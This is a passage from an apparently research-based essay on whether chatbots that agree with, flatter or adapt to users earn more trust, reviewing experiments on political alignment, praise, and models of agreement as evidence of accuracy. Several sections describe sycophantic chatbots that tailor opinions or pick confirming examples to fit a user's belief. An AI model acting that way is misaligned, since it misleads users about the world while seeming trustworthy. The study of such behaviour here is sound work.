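One suggested explanation is complementarity, the idea that people sometimes get on best with those who supply what they lack. An introvert may struggle to keep a conversation going with a reserved partner, while an extrovert keeps it going without noticing the effort. If that were the main reason, introverts might take fewer turns with the introverted chatbot, but the researchers found no significant link between the number of turns and the match in personality.

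When the researchers gave the chatbot a personality test, the extroverted persona also scored higher than the introverted one on agreeableness, conscientiousness and open-mindedness, and lower on negative emotion. An introvert may therefore have had little in common with the introverted chatbot.

Other experiments find some benefit from matching a fuller personality profile. *Vibe Check* (2025) scored how closely each user's personality matched the chatbot's and found that people with a closer match trusted it more. Much of that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for which version of the chatbot people had used. The match then explained only a further 2.5% of the variation in trust, which was statistically significant in some tests but not others.

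*People Affiliate more with AI that Resemble to Themselves* reports a stronger effect, but on affiliation (a sense of connection) rather than trust. The researchers made a chatbot either mirror each participant's scores on the five main personality traits or show the exact opposite profile. Participants felt much more affiliation with the mirroring chatbot and used more positive language when writing to it. This result is compatible with the British one, because someone can enjoy talking with a chatbot that resembles her without trusting its claims about taxes any more.

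The evidence that sharing a user's opinions increases trust is stronger than the evidence for sharing their personality. Similarity-attraction may explain part of the effect of shared opinions, but similarity doesn't always increase trust.

### Chatbots of the left and right

*When AI is (not) in your camp* examines a broader kind of match than agreement on one motion. It studies ideological fit, which is whether the user's political leanings match those the user perceives in the chatbot. The paper reports five preregistered studies (the researchers published their plans beforehand) with 3,293 people in American and German samples.

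The studies used both correlational and experimental designs. In studies 1, 2 and 4, conservatives and liberals each trusted chatbots more when the chatbots shared their political leaning. In studies 3a and 3b, the researchers varied how similar the chatbot seemed to the participant, and greater similarity raised both participants' trust in the chatbot and their intention to use it.

Without the manipulation, users might think a chatbot shares their opinions because they already trust it. A conservative who finds a chatbot helpful may assume that it is also sensible about politics, and so judge its views to be closer to her own.

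The paper also includes mediation analyses, which suggest that ideological fit raises trust because people perceive the chatbot as similar to them. These analyses are weaker evidence than they seem, because "the chatbot has my politics" and "the chatbot is similar to me politically" are nearly the same judgement. One will statistically account for the other almost regardless of the real mechanism.

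Study 4 included a task with real donations, in which the chatbot's recommendations influenced the behavior of people who did not know a particular charity. This is valuable because most of this research measures only ratings. However, the subgroup analysis was exploratory (the researchers had not planned it in advance), and when researchers look at several subgroups, one may show an effect by chance. The result is also weaker than evidence that people were influenced more by recommendations from a like-minded chatbot would be.

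Two other papers link shared political views to people's reliance on AI or their choice of chatbot. *How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?* reports three experiments with 513 people, in which those who saw their own political orientation in AI-generated text and images were more accepting of the AI and relied on it more. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026), participants could check news headlines with either a left-leaning or a right-leaning chatbot, and 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives the right-leaning one.

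The left-leaning chatbot had a wide appeal unrelated to matching, since 75.4% of moderates chose it. This makes liberals seem much keener than conservatives on a like-minded chatbot. Compared with moderates, liberals were 13 percentage points more likely to choose the chatbot that shared their politics, and conservatives were about 40 points more likely. Politics affected both groups' choices, and conservatives had to depart further from the common preference to get a match.

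### Does agreement earn trust, or does disagreement cost it?

The half-point gap in the British experiment could mean that agreement raises trust, that disagreement lowers it, or both. If agreement raises trust, a company could improve a neutral chatbot's ratings by making it take users' sides. Doing so wouldn't help if the gap comes only from disagreement, in which case the chatbot would just need to avoid contradicting people.

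The British experiment can't show whether agreement raises trust or disagreement lowers it, because every chatbot argued for one side. The 124 participants with neutral opinions partly make up for the lack of a neutral chatbot, since neither chatbot clearly agreed or disagreed with them. But Eder and colleagues fitted a straight line for each chatbot, so the table of trust ratings above necessarily shows people one point from neutral gaining about as much trust from agreement as they lose from disagreement. If only disagreement mattered, trust would stay flat among people who agreed with the chatbot and fall among those who disagreed. The researchers could check for this pattern by allowing the line to bend at neutral.

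*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* includes the comparison missing from the British study. The researchers randomly assigned 83 students to a reinforcing, opposing or balanced chatbot. The reinforcing chatbot gave replies like "I completely agree with you, because...", and the opposing one said it disagreed and gave a reason. The balanced one answered each of the user's points with one argument for it and one against.

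| Chatbot | Participants | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 29 | 5.49 |
| Reinforcing | 27 | 5.17 |
| Opposing | 27 | 4.56 |

Both the balanced and the reinforcing chatbot scored significantly higher than the opposing one. The researchers report no significant difference between the first two. A rough 95% confidence interval, estimated from the averages and spread of the ratings, runs from a 0.73-point lead for the balanced chatbot to a 0.09-point lead for the reinforcing one. Agreeing with users therefore probably earned the reinforcing chatbot very little extra trust, if any, over the balanced one.

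Three features of the study weaken this evidence. The first is that its questionnaire covered impartiality as well as the quality of information. For example, participants rated whether the chatbot's advice seemed objective, with "no hidden agenda". A chatbot that presents both sides has an advantage on such an item, and might have scored no better than the reinforcing one on credibility alone.

The order of events may also have favoured the balanced chatbot. Before rating their chatbot, participants had a further discussion with a research assistant they believed was another participant. The research assistant followed a script that began by disagreeing with them. People whose chatbot had only supported their views then heard objections it had never mentioned, and some may have rated it lower as a result.

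Finally, the opposing chatbot was instructed to contradict whatever the participant said, so it changed sides when participants did. Three people called it pushy or rigid. This behaviour may explain some of the trust it lost, and a chatbot that calmly kept to one unwelcome opinion might have lost less.

The study therefore gives stronger evidence that disagreement lowers trust than that agreement raises it, but it doesn't show that agreement has no effect. Even the balanced chatbot gave every user an argument in favour of their view. A stricter test would use a chatbot that gave no support.

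### How large the effect is, and where it might not hold

Shared opinions account for only a small part of why some people trust a chatbot more than others do. In the British experiment, the participant's opinion and the chatbot's position together explained 4.9% of the variation in trust ratings. The rest comes from other differences between people and conversations, such as attitudes to AI or how well the exchange went.

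Average trust ratings can differ noticeably even when agreement explains only a small share of the variation in them. The regression figures imply that a typical participant's opinion was about 0.9 points from neutral. Such a participant would trust the agreeing chatbot about 0.48 points more than the disagreeing one, which is 12% of the range from 1 to 5. Allowing for sampling error, the true gap is probably between 0.35 and 0.6 points.

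In the phone-plan stories that McGrath and colleagues used to test the same scale, trust differed by 43% of the range between obviously good and obviously bad recommendations. Sharing an opinion changed trust by a little more than a quarter of that amount. The comparison is rough because one study used imagined events and the other used real conversations. But it suggests that agreement won't usually outweigh blatant incompetence, though it could easily hide a modest difference in accuracy between two chatbots.

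The gap is also in line with those in the other experiments. The reinforcing and opposing chatbots in the student study differed by 10% of the range, and the gap in Cheng and colleagues' live chats about personal conflicts was 6%.

The British estimate may be slightly too low because the questionnaire mismeasured some people's opinions. For example, one statement said that we need more reliable data on how taxing the rich affects growth. Agreeing counted as support for the tax, although an opponent could easily agree too. Such errors put some people nearer to a chatbot's position than they really were, which usually makes the effect of agreement look smaller.

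The effect has the same direction in Britain, the United States and Germany, and for both single issues and general political leanings. This is good evidence that it isn't limited to American party politics. We can infer little from it about most of the world, where people may use chatbots differently and attach different meanings to open disagreement.

There is less evidence on how the effect varies by topic. Eder and colleagues combined the five motions in their main analysis, so their result doesn't show whether the effect was larger for hate speech, for example, than for space exploration. They also chose motions on which people disagreed only moderately. The student study used a single question, which its researchers describe as abstract and unlikely to touch most people's identity. People may well react more strongly when a chatbot argues against their views on abortion or immigration,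 and their trust could then fall by more than any of these figures.

Longer use could instead weaken the effect. The British participants had used their chatbot for five minutes at most, and its opinion was one of the few things they had learned about it. A person who has used the same chatbot for a year has seen it get recipes, spreadsheets and train times right or wrong, so one argument about taxes may affect their trust much less. None of these experiments followed people for long enough to find out.

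## Which part of agreement affects trust: the conclusion, the reasons, the tone or the group label?

A chatbot that agrees with its user usually does several things at once. Suppose a user says she supports higher taxes on the rich, and the chatbot replies, "Great point! Like most progressives, I think the rich should pay more, because inequality is unfair." The reply agrees with her conclusion, praises her, gives a reason she probably accepts and puts the chatbot on her political side. If she then trusts it more, any of these could have caused the increase.

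If trust depends on tone, a chatbot could tell people unwelcome things politely and keep their trust, but politeness won't help much if trust depends on the conclusion. Four studies separate some of these components, though none separates them all.

### Praise can make agreement look insincere

In the experiment by Sun and Wang, 224 Americans discussed driverless cars with a chatbot for about six minutes. The chatbot either adapted to the participant's opinion or stayed balanced, and its manner was either complimentary or neutral. The adapting chatbot had instructions to tell supporters only about the benefits of the cars and sceptics only about the risks. All four versions drew on the same background information.

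Participants then rated the chatbot's authenticity from 1 to 7, on statements such as "The LLM agent's messages seemed insincere" (scored in reverse).

| Manner | Adapted to the user | Stayed balanced | Effect of adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 | −0.48 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 | +0.38 |

When a chatbot adapted its opinions to the user's, it seemed less authentic if it was also complimentary and more authentic if its tone was neutral. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept a single friendly signal as genuine but start to see agreement and praise together as a strategy. One participant whose chatbot did both compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. Another participant had a neutral chatbot that had been instructed to agree with him whatever he said, but he didn't think it agreed because of its programming. "I think I was making good points about the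 future of driverless cars," he wrote.

Sun and Wang conclude that adapting lowers trust when the chatbot is complimentary and raises it when the chatbot is neutral. Their evidence is indirect, because they report average authenticity for the four groups but not average trust. They instead use a mediation analysis to estimate how much adapting changed trust by changing authenticity. For cognitive trust, which includes judgements of whether the chatbot is reliable and informed, this effect was 0.16 points lower with a complimentary manner than with a neutral one. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 0.01 to 0.37, so the true difference could be close to zero.

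The authenticity ratings are uncertain too, because the published standard errors imply a margin of error of almost 0.6 points on each effect in the table. Only the difference between the two effects is statistically significant. Participants also barely noticed the difference in manner. For qualities such as warmth and friendliness, they gave the complimentary chatbot an average of 4.97 and the neutral one 4.81.

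### Even a balanced chatbot can provoke resistance

The adapting chatbot also provoked less "reactance", the irritation and defensiveness people feel when something seems to threaten their freedom to think or act as they choose. Sun and Wang measured it by asking participants how annoyed or angry they felt and whether they had looked for flaws in the replies. Reactance averaged 2.09 with the adapting chatbot and 2.75 with the balanced one. The chatbot's manner made no clear difference to it.

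The balanced chatbot apparently irritated some people just by repeatedly mentioning points on both sides, even though it never took the opposite side. In the mediation analysis, the lower reactance accounted for a rise of 0.25 points in cognitive trust, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.42. The estimate for affective trust, a feeling of emotional connection with the chatbot, was −0.01, although the paper reports that effect as significant too.

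Participants reported their reactance and their trust in the same questionnaire, so the analysis can't show which came first. Someone who already distrusts a chatbot is likely to look for flaws in what it says.

Praise itself gave people a stronger sense of talking with someone (an average of 4.10 for the complimentary chatbot, compared with 3.56 for the neutral one), and this feeling was associated with higher trust. Compliments may therefore raise trust by making a chatbot seem more like a person, but also lower it by making its agreement seem fake. Which effect is larger may depend on whether the chatbot also changes its position to suit the user.

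### Flattery, excitement and uncritical agreement

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) introduces a questionnaire that divides sycophancy into three parts. In each of two studies, nearly 300 people read a conversation between a human user and a chatbot with instructions either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. Participants rated the chatbot on 16 statements about sycophancy, eight of which make up the final questionnaire, and on three trust items from the Jian scale.

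The table shows how strongly each part of agreement correlated with trust. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Part of the scale | Example statement | Correlation with trust, first study | Correlation with trust, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | "Supported A's viewpoint" | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | "Showed excessive flattery" | −0.26 | −0.34 |
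| Excitement | "Appeared excited to engage with A" | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Whole scale | | −0.08 | −0.11 |

Excitement and obsequiousness have opposite associations with trust, which largely cancel out in the total sycophancy score. A researcher who used only the total would conclude that sycophancy is almost unrelated to trust.

Uncritical agreement may slightly increase trust, although the figures for it seem to show no effect. B's agreement often came with flattery, so distrust of flattery may have hidden a benefit of agreement. Those two parts of the scale had a correlation of 0.61 in the first study and 0.49 in the second. After a rough correction using the published correlations, an extra standard deviation of agreement went with about 0.20 standard deviations more trust in the first study and 0.14 in the second, among chatbots that readers found equally obsequious and equally excited.

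The raters were also onlookers. B agreed with A, a stranger to them, and Rehani and colleagues did not measure whether the raters themselves sided with A. A chatbot that supports A disagrees with any rater who thinks A behaved badly. If raters who sided with A trusted the agreeable chatbot more and the others trusted it less, the two effects would cancel out and leave a correlation near zero.

These results are correlations between ratings that the same person gave at the same time. "Excessive" is a criticism, so a reader who distrusts B for some other reason may be quicker to call its praise excessive. The results therefore don't show that removing the flattery would raise trust.

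Comparing sycophantic and ordinary personas can't show which part of sycophancy matters, because one set of instructions can change several traits at once. In the second study, the sycophantic instructions raised average ratings of uncritical agreement from 3.01 to 4.20, obsequiousness from 2.37 to 3.64 and excitement from 3.61 to 4.01.

### The right reasons for the wrong decision

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people look for an AI advisor that agrees with them about what to do or about why. 121 people in Britain and the United States answered a questionnaire about their values, such as how much they care about personal success or about the people close to them. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three advisors, and chose the advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision.

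In one dilemma, a close friend's birthday party clashes with preparing for a presentation at work. The table shows the advice for someone who values friends above success, and how often participants chose each advisor across all eight dilemmas.

| What the advisor shares with the user | Advice in this dilemma | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons only | Stay at home, because you'll be a better friend if you don't overextend yourself | 40% |
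| Decision and reasons | Go, because being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go, because it will strengthen your reputation | 29% |

People most often chose the advisor that used their values to argue for the opposite decision. Its lead over each of the other two advisors was statistically significant. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advice to show them an alternative, and may find one easier to consider when it appeals to something they care about.

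Shared reasons can't be the whole explanation, though. The advisor that shared both the decision and the reasons led the one that shared only the decision by just 1.9 percentage points, well within the margin of error. The lead should have been clear if shared reasons were attractive in themselves. Participants may not have noticed the difference between the two advisors. When other people compared pairs of replies that recommended the same option, they rated the difference between the reasons at only 3.02 out of 5 on average.

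If a fourth advisor that shared neither the decision nor the reasons had been included and had also been popular, that would suggest that people simply like a contrary recommendation. Park and colleagues had written suitable replies but showed each participant only three of the four.

A more basic problem is that the researchers inferred "the user's decision" from the values questionnaire and never asked participants what they would do. A person who values friendship highly may still want to stay at home and prepare for work. In that case, the "reasons only" advisor recommends what she wants to do, and choosing it would show a preference for agreement.

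In the next part of the study, participants imagined using the same advisors for new tasks and could also refuse them all. They considered asking an advisor for advice or letting it act for them. Some tasks were personal, such as apologising to someone, and others affected other people, such as screening job candidates. Participants also chose whether to let an advisor draft replies to their friends, and they could edit the drafts before sending them.

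| Task | Chose no advisor | Decision and reasons | Decision only | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise on a personal task | 11% | 41% | 30% | 29% |
| Advise on a task affecting others | 13% | 34% | 30% | 36% |
| Draft a reply to a friend | 27% | 38% | 32% | 29% |
| Act on a personal task | 37% | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| Act on a task affecting others | 40% | 32% | 34% | 34% |

The last three columns show only how the choices that went to an advisor were divided. None of the gaps between advisors is statistically significant, and the earlier preference for the "reasons only" advisor had disappeared. Among people who chose an advisor at least once in this part, the balance between the "reasons only" advisor and the fully matching advisor shifted by 12.9 percentage points towards the fully matching one.

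One interpretation is that people welcome a surprising recommendation when they can read and reject it, but want an advisor that acts for them to make the decisions they would make themselves. However, participants had seen the advisors' replies to the dilemmas but not to the new tasks, so they had to guess what each advisor would do. That alone could have weakened their preferences. The shift also appeared across all the tasks combined, including those where the advisor would only advise.

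Park and colleagues did not ask for trust ratings. The 40% figure doesn't show that people trusted the "reasons only" advisor most, because a person may consult an advisor for a fresh view without expecting it to be right. The refusals are probably better evidence about trust, since letting a chatbot act means depending on it. When the choice was about letting a chatbot act, participants refused all three advisors in 38% of cases, even though one matched their values in both decision and reasons.

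### Democratic and Republican chatbots

People usually infer opinions from a political label. In *When AI is (not) in your camp*, conservatives trusted a conservative chatbot more, which could be because of the shared label or the opinions they assumed went with it.

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, separated agreement from the group label. They asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue and write their opinion on it. They then randomly assigned which party a chatbot spoke for and whether it agreed or disagreed with that opinion. For example, its first message to a Democrat might begin, "From the viewpoint of many Republicans, I agree with you."

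The researchers mainly studied hostility between the parties, but they also measured participants' trust in AI, satisfaction with the discussion and willingness to discuss politics with members of the party the chatbot had represented. The table shows how far each average fell below the average for participants whose chatbot represented their own party and agreed with them. Participants rated their satisfaction and willingness from 1 to 5.

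| Chatbot | Trust in AI | Satisfaction | Willingness to discuss politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | −0.50 | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Other party, agreed | −0.45 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Other party, disagreed | −0.26 | −0.71 | −0.82 |

Satisfaction depended mainly on agreement, which raised it by about 0.6 points on average across the two labels. A shared party label added about 0.1. The label mattered more for willingness to discuss politics, which is unsurprising because the question was about that party.

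Agreement went with more trust in AI when the chatbot represented the participant's own party, but with less trust when it represented the other party. Trust was lowest after talking with an own-party chatbot that disagreed with the participant or an other-party chatbot that agreed. People seem to have responded to whether the chatbot's stance fitted its party label.

The wording of the trust question is a likely explanation. In the published questionnaire, participants were asked whether AI systems such as ChatGPT can be trusted to give "a fair and accurate representation of what someone thinks or says". A Democrat who hears a "Republican" chatbot agree with her about gun control may conclude that it is misrepresenting Republicans. Participants also rated how accurately the chatbot had represented its party, and those ratings were above the midpoint when it took the stance expected of that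 party and below the midpoint when it didn't. The lower trust may therefore be a judgement about accuracy rather than a dislike of disagreement.

Kim and colleagues asked about trust in AI systems in general, not in the chatbot itself, and did not plan the trust analysis in advance. The size of the effects is also hard to judge. The questionnaire lists only "yes" and "no" as answers, but the standard errors in the results are too large for a yes-or-no question, so participants probably answered on a longer scale after the conversation.

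The disagreement was also mild. Only 54% of people whose own party's chatbot disagreed with them said afterwards that it had mostly disagreed. The disagreeing chatbots had an extra instruction to correct people's mistaken ideas about how much members of each party agree with one another, so they differed from the agreeing chatbots in what they talked about as well as in the side they took.

### What researchers have isolated so far

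Researchers have separated tone from stance more successfully than they have separated reasons or group labels from it. Sun and Wang separated praise from stance. Eder and colleagues did the same with personality, so personality can't explain the half-point gap in trust that they found. Their chatbot also had no party label, although users could guess its politics from what it said about taxes.

That leaves the conclusion and the reasons, which are still mixed together. A chatbot that argued for higher taxes also gave reasons for them, which supporters probably found familiar and convincing. They may have trusted it because it shared their conclusion or because it reasoned as they do. Park and colleagues separated the conclusion from the reasons but measured which advisor people chose, while Kim and colleagues separated stance from group label but asked about AI in general.

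Researchers could separate the effect of the conclusion from that of the reasons by having a chatbot defend the tax for a reason its supporters reject, such as driving rich people out of the country. If supporters trusted that chatbot more than one that opposed the tax because it would hurt the poor, the shared conclusion would raise trust even without shared reasons.

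## When is it reasonable to trust a source because it agrees?

People can reasonably trust a chatbot more because it agrees with them. A teacher who has lost the answer key to a true-or-false test could still pick out the best pupils if she knows the subject, because the pupils whose answers match hers most often probably got the most right.

### The argument for questions with two answers

Suppose a user answers a long series of yes-or-no questions and has a probability *p* of getting each one right. An advisor answers the same questions without knowing her answers, and is right with probability *q*. They agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer to give. If their mistakes are unrelated, the probability that they agree is:

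agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, use this formula to show that better advisors agree more often with anyone who does better than a coin toss. Each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 2*p* − 1 points of agreement, which is positive whenever *p* is above one half. For a user who is right 70% of the time, it adds 0.4 points:

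| Advisor's accuracy | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| 60% | 42% | 12% | 54% |
| 90% | 63% | 3% | 66% |
| 100% | 70% | 0% | 70% |

The user can therefore tell an advisor who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time without learning any correct answers, but it takes many questions. After 15 questions with each, there is still about a 30% chance that the worse advisor has agreed with her at least as often as the better one.

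Kurvers and colleagues found that people who agreed more with the others were also more accurate in all four datasets they tested, which covered cancer diagnoses, political forecasts and a quiz about city sizes. The rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.56 for breast cancer and 0.83 or 0.84 for the other three. People's decisions in these datasets were moderately correlated, so agreement can still indicate accuracy when people share some errors.

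The table also shows that an independent advisor can't agree with this user more than 70% of the time in the long run, because even a perfect advisor disagrees whenever she is wrong. If an advisor agrees with her 95% of the time, it must be copying her or making the same mistakes. Twenty questions would be enough to make her suspicious, since a perfect independent advisor would have less than a 1% chance of matching 19 or more of her answers.

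But she has to know how often she is wrong. If she overestimates her accuracy and believes she is right 95% of the time, she will conclude from the same formula that an advisor who agrees with her 95% of the time is perfect. Her reasoning is sound, but the overestimate leads her to mistake a chatbot that copies her for one that is never wrong.

### How much one agreement is worth

Participants in the British experiment discussed only one motion with the chatbot, so they had one agreement or disagreement to judge it by. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be 90% or 60% accurate, which makes her initial estimate of its accuracy 75%. The table shows what her estimate should be after a single independent answer.

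| How sure she is of her own answer | Estimate if the chatbot agrees | Estimate if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 76.5% | 72.8% |
| 95% | 77.8% | 67.6% |

When a user expects a chatbot to agree with her, disagreement changes her estimate of its reliability more than agreement does. Similarly, in the student experiment with reinforcing, opposing and balanced chatbots, disagreement seemed to lower trust more than agreement raised it. Participants may not have reasoned this way, but the pattern alone doesn't show that they were irrational.

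Disagreement also matters more when a user is surer of her answer. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people judge advisors this way when nobody tells them who was right. Someone who is certain of an answer can be equally certain that an advisor who disagrees is wrong, while someone who is guessing learns little about the advisor from agreement or disagreement. By giving more weight to the answers she is sure of, a user can even discover that an advisor is more accurate than she is.

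### When the user and the advisor make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that the user's and the advisor's mistakes are unrelated. If both rely on the same misleading newspaper, they will both repeat its errors, and the user will count that agreement as evidence that the advisor is accurate.

Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, show mathematically that even a small shared bias can have a large effect. They imagine people who learn which sources to trust by comparing reports with their own reasoning, which they wrongly assume to be unbiased. Accuracy here is the correlation between someone's conclusions and the truth, and bias is the correlation between their errors and a political position. In the simplest version of the model, a person's trust in a source settles at:

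trust = source's accuracy + (person's bias × source's bias) / person's accuracy

Suppose a left-leaning user has an accuracy of 0.2 and a bias of 0.1, and a left-leaning source has an accuracy of 0.3 and a bias of 0.6. Her trust in the source will be 0.3 + (0.1 × 0.6)/0.2, or 0.6, which is more than she would trust an unbiased source with an accuracy of 0.5. A user with the same accuracy and an equal bias to the right will have zero trust in the left-leaning source.

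The effect is large because the formula divides by the user's own accuracy. Someone who knows she can work out little about climate change by herself expects her conclusions to match even an excellent source's only weakly. When a source's conclusions match hers slightly better because they both lean the same way, she takes the match as strong evidence that the source is accurate.

Reading sources from both sides doesn't necessarily help a biased user, because she judges them all by the same biased reasoning. In a version of the model where people are also unsure of their own accuracy, biased users can become overconfident, like the user who thinks she is right 95% of the time.

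Gentzkow and colleagues did not test the model on people, so it can't show how much of the half-point gap in the British experiment came from shared bias. But it does show that people can differ widely in how much they trust the same source without being careless or hostile to the other side.

### When the advisor adapts to the user

A chatbot that copies all of a user's answers always agrees with her and is exactly as accurate as she is. Its agreement is not evidence of accuracy, because it would have agreed whatever she said.

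A chatbot is sometimes right to adapt its answer to a user's opinion. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring sycophancy, assumes that a rational advisor should treat that opinion as evidence. If a nurse tells a chatbot that a rash looks like measles, the chatbot has good reason to take measles more seriously. But if it then says "measles", the nurse can't count that as an independent opinion.

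*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) examines what happens to a user who makes this error repeatedly. She tells a chatbot her theory, and it responds with examples that fit. Her only mistake in updating her beliefs is to treat the examples as a fair sample of the world. Each example makes her more confident in her theory, although the chatbot would have found examples for a different theory just as readily. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many such users, the conversations bring beliefs no closer to the truth.

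The researchers then ran an experiment with 557 people, who saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but a natural guess is "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. For someone who guessed "increases by 2", one version of the chatbot might confirm the guess with 8, 10, 12, and another might disconfirm it with 2, 8, 14. A random version ignored the guess and took the next sequence of even numbers from a list.

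| Chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 |

People who used the random version found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. Their confidence fell sharply, which was mostly appropriate because about 70% of them still had the wrong rule. The size of that fall is also the least certain figure in the table, because 16% of the group gave no final rating. The study measured confidence in the rule, not trust in the chatbot, but it shows how evidence chosen to fit a user's belief can mislead them even when every example is true.

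Conlon and Schwardmann argue that users can protect themselves from sycophancy by expecting it. In their model, users who know how slanted a chatbot's advice is can allow for the slant, and only unexpected sycophancy misleads them. This would help explain why an ordinary chatbot drew people with opposite leanings closer together even though it favoured each person's own side. It did this more for people who used AI at least weekly, who may know better what to expect.

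In the model from *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026), a perfectly rational user can become confident in a false belief even after learning that the chatbot may be sycophantic.

The two models may differ mainly in how much the user knows. If a user has learned that a chatbot usually gives three arguments for her side and two against, she can take notice when most of its arguments are against her, but if she knows only that it might be sycophantic, she can't tell which replies to discount.

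### When the user is usually wrong

Suppose a quiz is full of questions like whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, and a user gets only 30% right. By the formula, an advisor with 90% accuracy will agree with her 34% of the time, and one with 60% accuracy will agree 46% of the time. So she should trust an advisor less the more it agrees with her. A user who is right half the time learns nothing from agreement, because every independent advisor agrees with her half the time.

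A user may feel confident in an answer even when it is wrong. Koriat (2012) found in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* that people's confidence in an answer depends on how widely others share it, not on whether it is correct. On questions that most people got wrong, going with the more confident member of a pair led to worse decisions than the better individual made.

Kurvers and colleagues suggest comparing each advisor with many people, so that the result doesn't depend on one person who may do worse than chance. This doesn't help when a misconception is popular, because most of the other people share it. In their data, agreement with other people was not associated with higher accuracy on cases that the majority got wrong.

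### What accuracy means when a question turns on values

The formula applies only to questions with a correct answer, and "should the rich pay more tax?" may not have one. Parts of the question are factual, such as how much money the tax would raise and how many rich people would leave. Those parts have answers, even if nobody knows them yet, and the argument applies to each of them separately. The rest depends on how much someone cares about equality compared with, say, economic growth.

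If moral questions have correct answers, the formula could apply to them too. But a user would have no way to find out whether she does better than chance on them, so she couldn't tell whether agreement is a good or bad sign.

Alternatively, a good answer might be the one that fits the user's own values, so an accurate answer would be the one she would reach if she were well informed and had thought it through. Shared values would then be a good reason for trust. Someone who wants help choosing a charity, for example, should prefer a chatbot that shares her priorities, because it is more likely to recommend what she would choose. Batista and Griffiths similarly accept that matching the user is often right in creative work.

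However, a chatbot that shares her priorities can still be wrong about which charity spends its money well. Her first opinion may also differ from the one she would hold after some thought, so a chatbot that repeats it could be inaccurate even by this standard.

A participant in the British experiment who called the pro-tax chatbot "reliable" may have meant that its facts were accurate or that its values were right. Agreement on the tax is better evidence that its values were right than that its facts were accurate.

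### Do people choose agreeing advisors or accurate ones?

Researchers have tested how people use agreement by giving them tasks with known answers and computer-controlled advisors. In one of Pescetelli and Yeung's experiments, 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots, both before and after hearing an advisor's opinion. Each of the four advisors had a different combination of accuracy (about 80% or 60%) and rate of agreement with the participant (about 80% or 60%). Half of the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong.

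Without feedback, participants trusted the agreeing advisors more, but their trust ratings did not differ reliably between accurate and inaccurate advisors. With feedback, accuracy had the larger effect, though agreement still raised trust. The inaccurate but agreeing advisor was designed to agree with participants slightly more often when they were wrong than when they were right, so its agreement should have made them slightly less sure of their answers.

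In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) examined which advisors people choose to consult. They ran nine experiments and analysed results from 360 participants. In each experiment, participants got advice from two advisors in turn, then chose between them on a further set of questions. Some participants judged dots, and others judged when historical events had happened.

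| Choice | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the more accurate advisor over the less accurate one | 57% | 45% (not significant) | 67% |
| Chose the more agreeing advisor over the less agreeing one | 61% | 63% | 52% (not significant) |
| Chose the agreeing advisor over the accurate one | 46% (not significant) | 51% (not significant) | 17% |

"Not significant" here means that the figure was not reliably different from 50%.

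The formula helps to explain the first row. Participants judged the dots correctly 71% of the time, so the more accurate advisor agreed with them on about 63% of questions and the less accurate one on 54%. They had 60 questions with each advisor to notice the difference. On the dates, they were right only 59% of the time, which shrank the gap in agreement to about 4 points. Over 15 questions with each advisor, that is less than one extra agreement, so without feedback they had almost no way to tell which advisor was more accurate.

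In both tasks, participants without feedback preferred the advisor that agreed with them more. Participants who received feedback on the dates showed no detectable preference, but they did not differ significantly from those without feedback. The evidence that feedback helps people find accurate advisors is much stronger. When choosing between an agreeing advisor and an accurate one, participants with feedback picked the accurate one 83% of the time.

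Jaquiery and Yeung had expected participants who received no feedback to choose the agreeing advisor more often than the accurate one, but on average they chose each about half the time. Individuals differed widely, and some always chose the agreeing advisor while others always chose the accurate one. The researchers suggest that some participants may prefer agreement and others accuracy, or that people who can't tell the advisors apart may settle on one for arbitrary reasons.

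They also suggest that the agreeing advisor aroused suspicion. In the dots task, it backed 80% of participants' answers whether those answers were right or wrong, so it agreed with many of their guesses too. An independent advisor could not have agreed with them more than 71% of the time in the long run. Sixty questions are too few to show with any certainty that the advisor wasn't independent, but some participants may have sensed that it agreed too often.

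## Do users still trust an agreeing chatbot when it is inaccurate?

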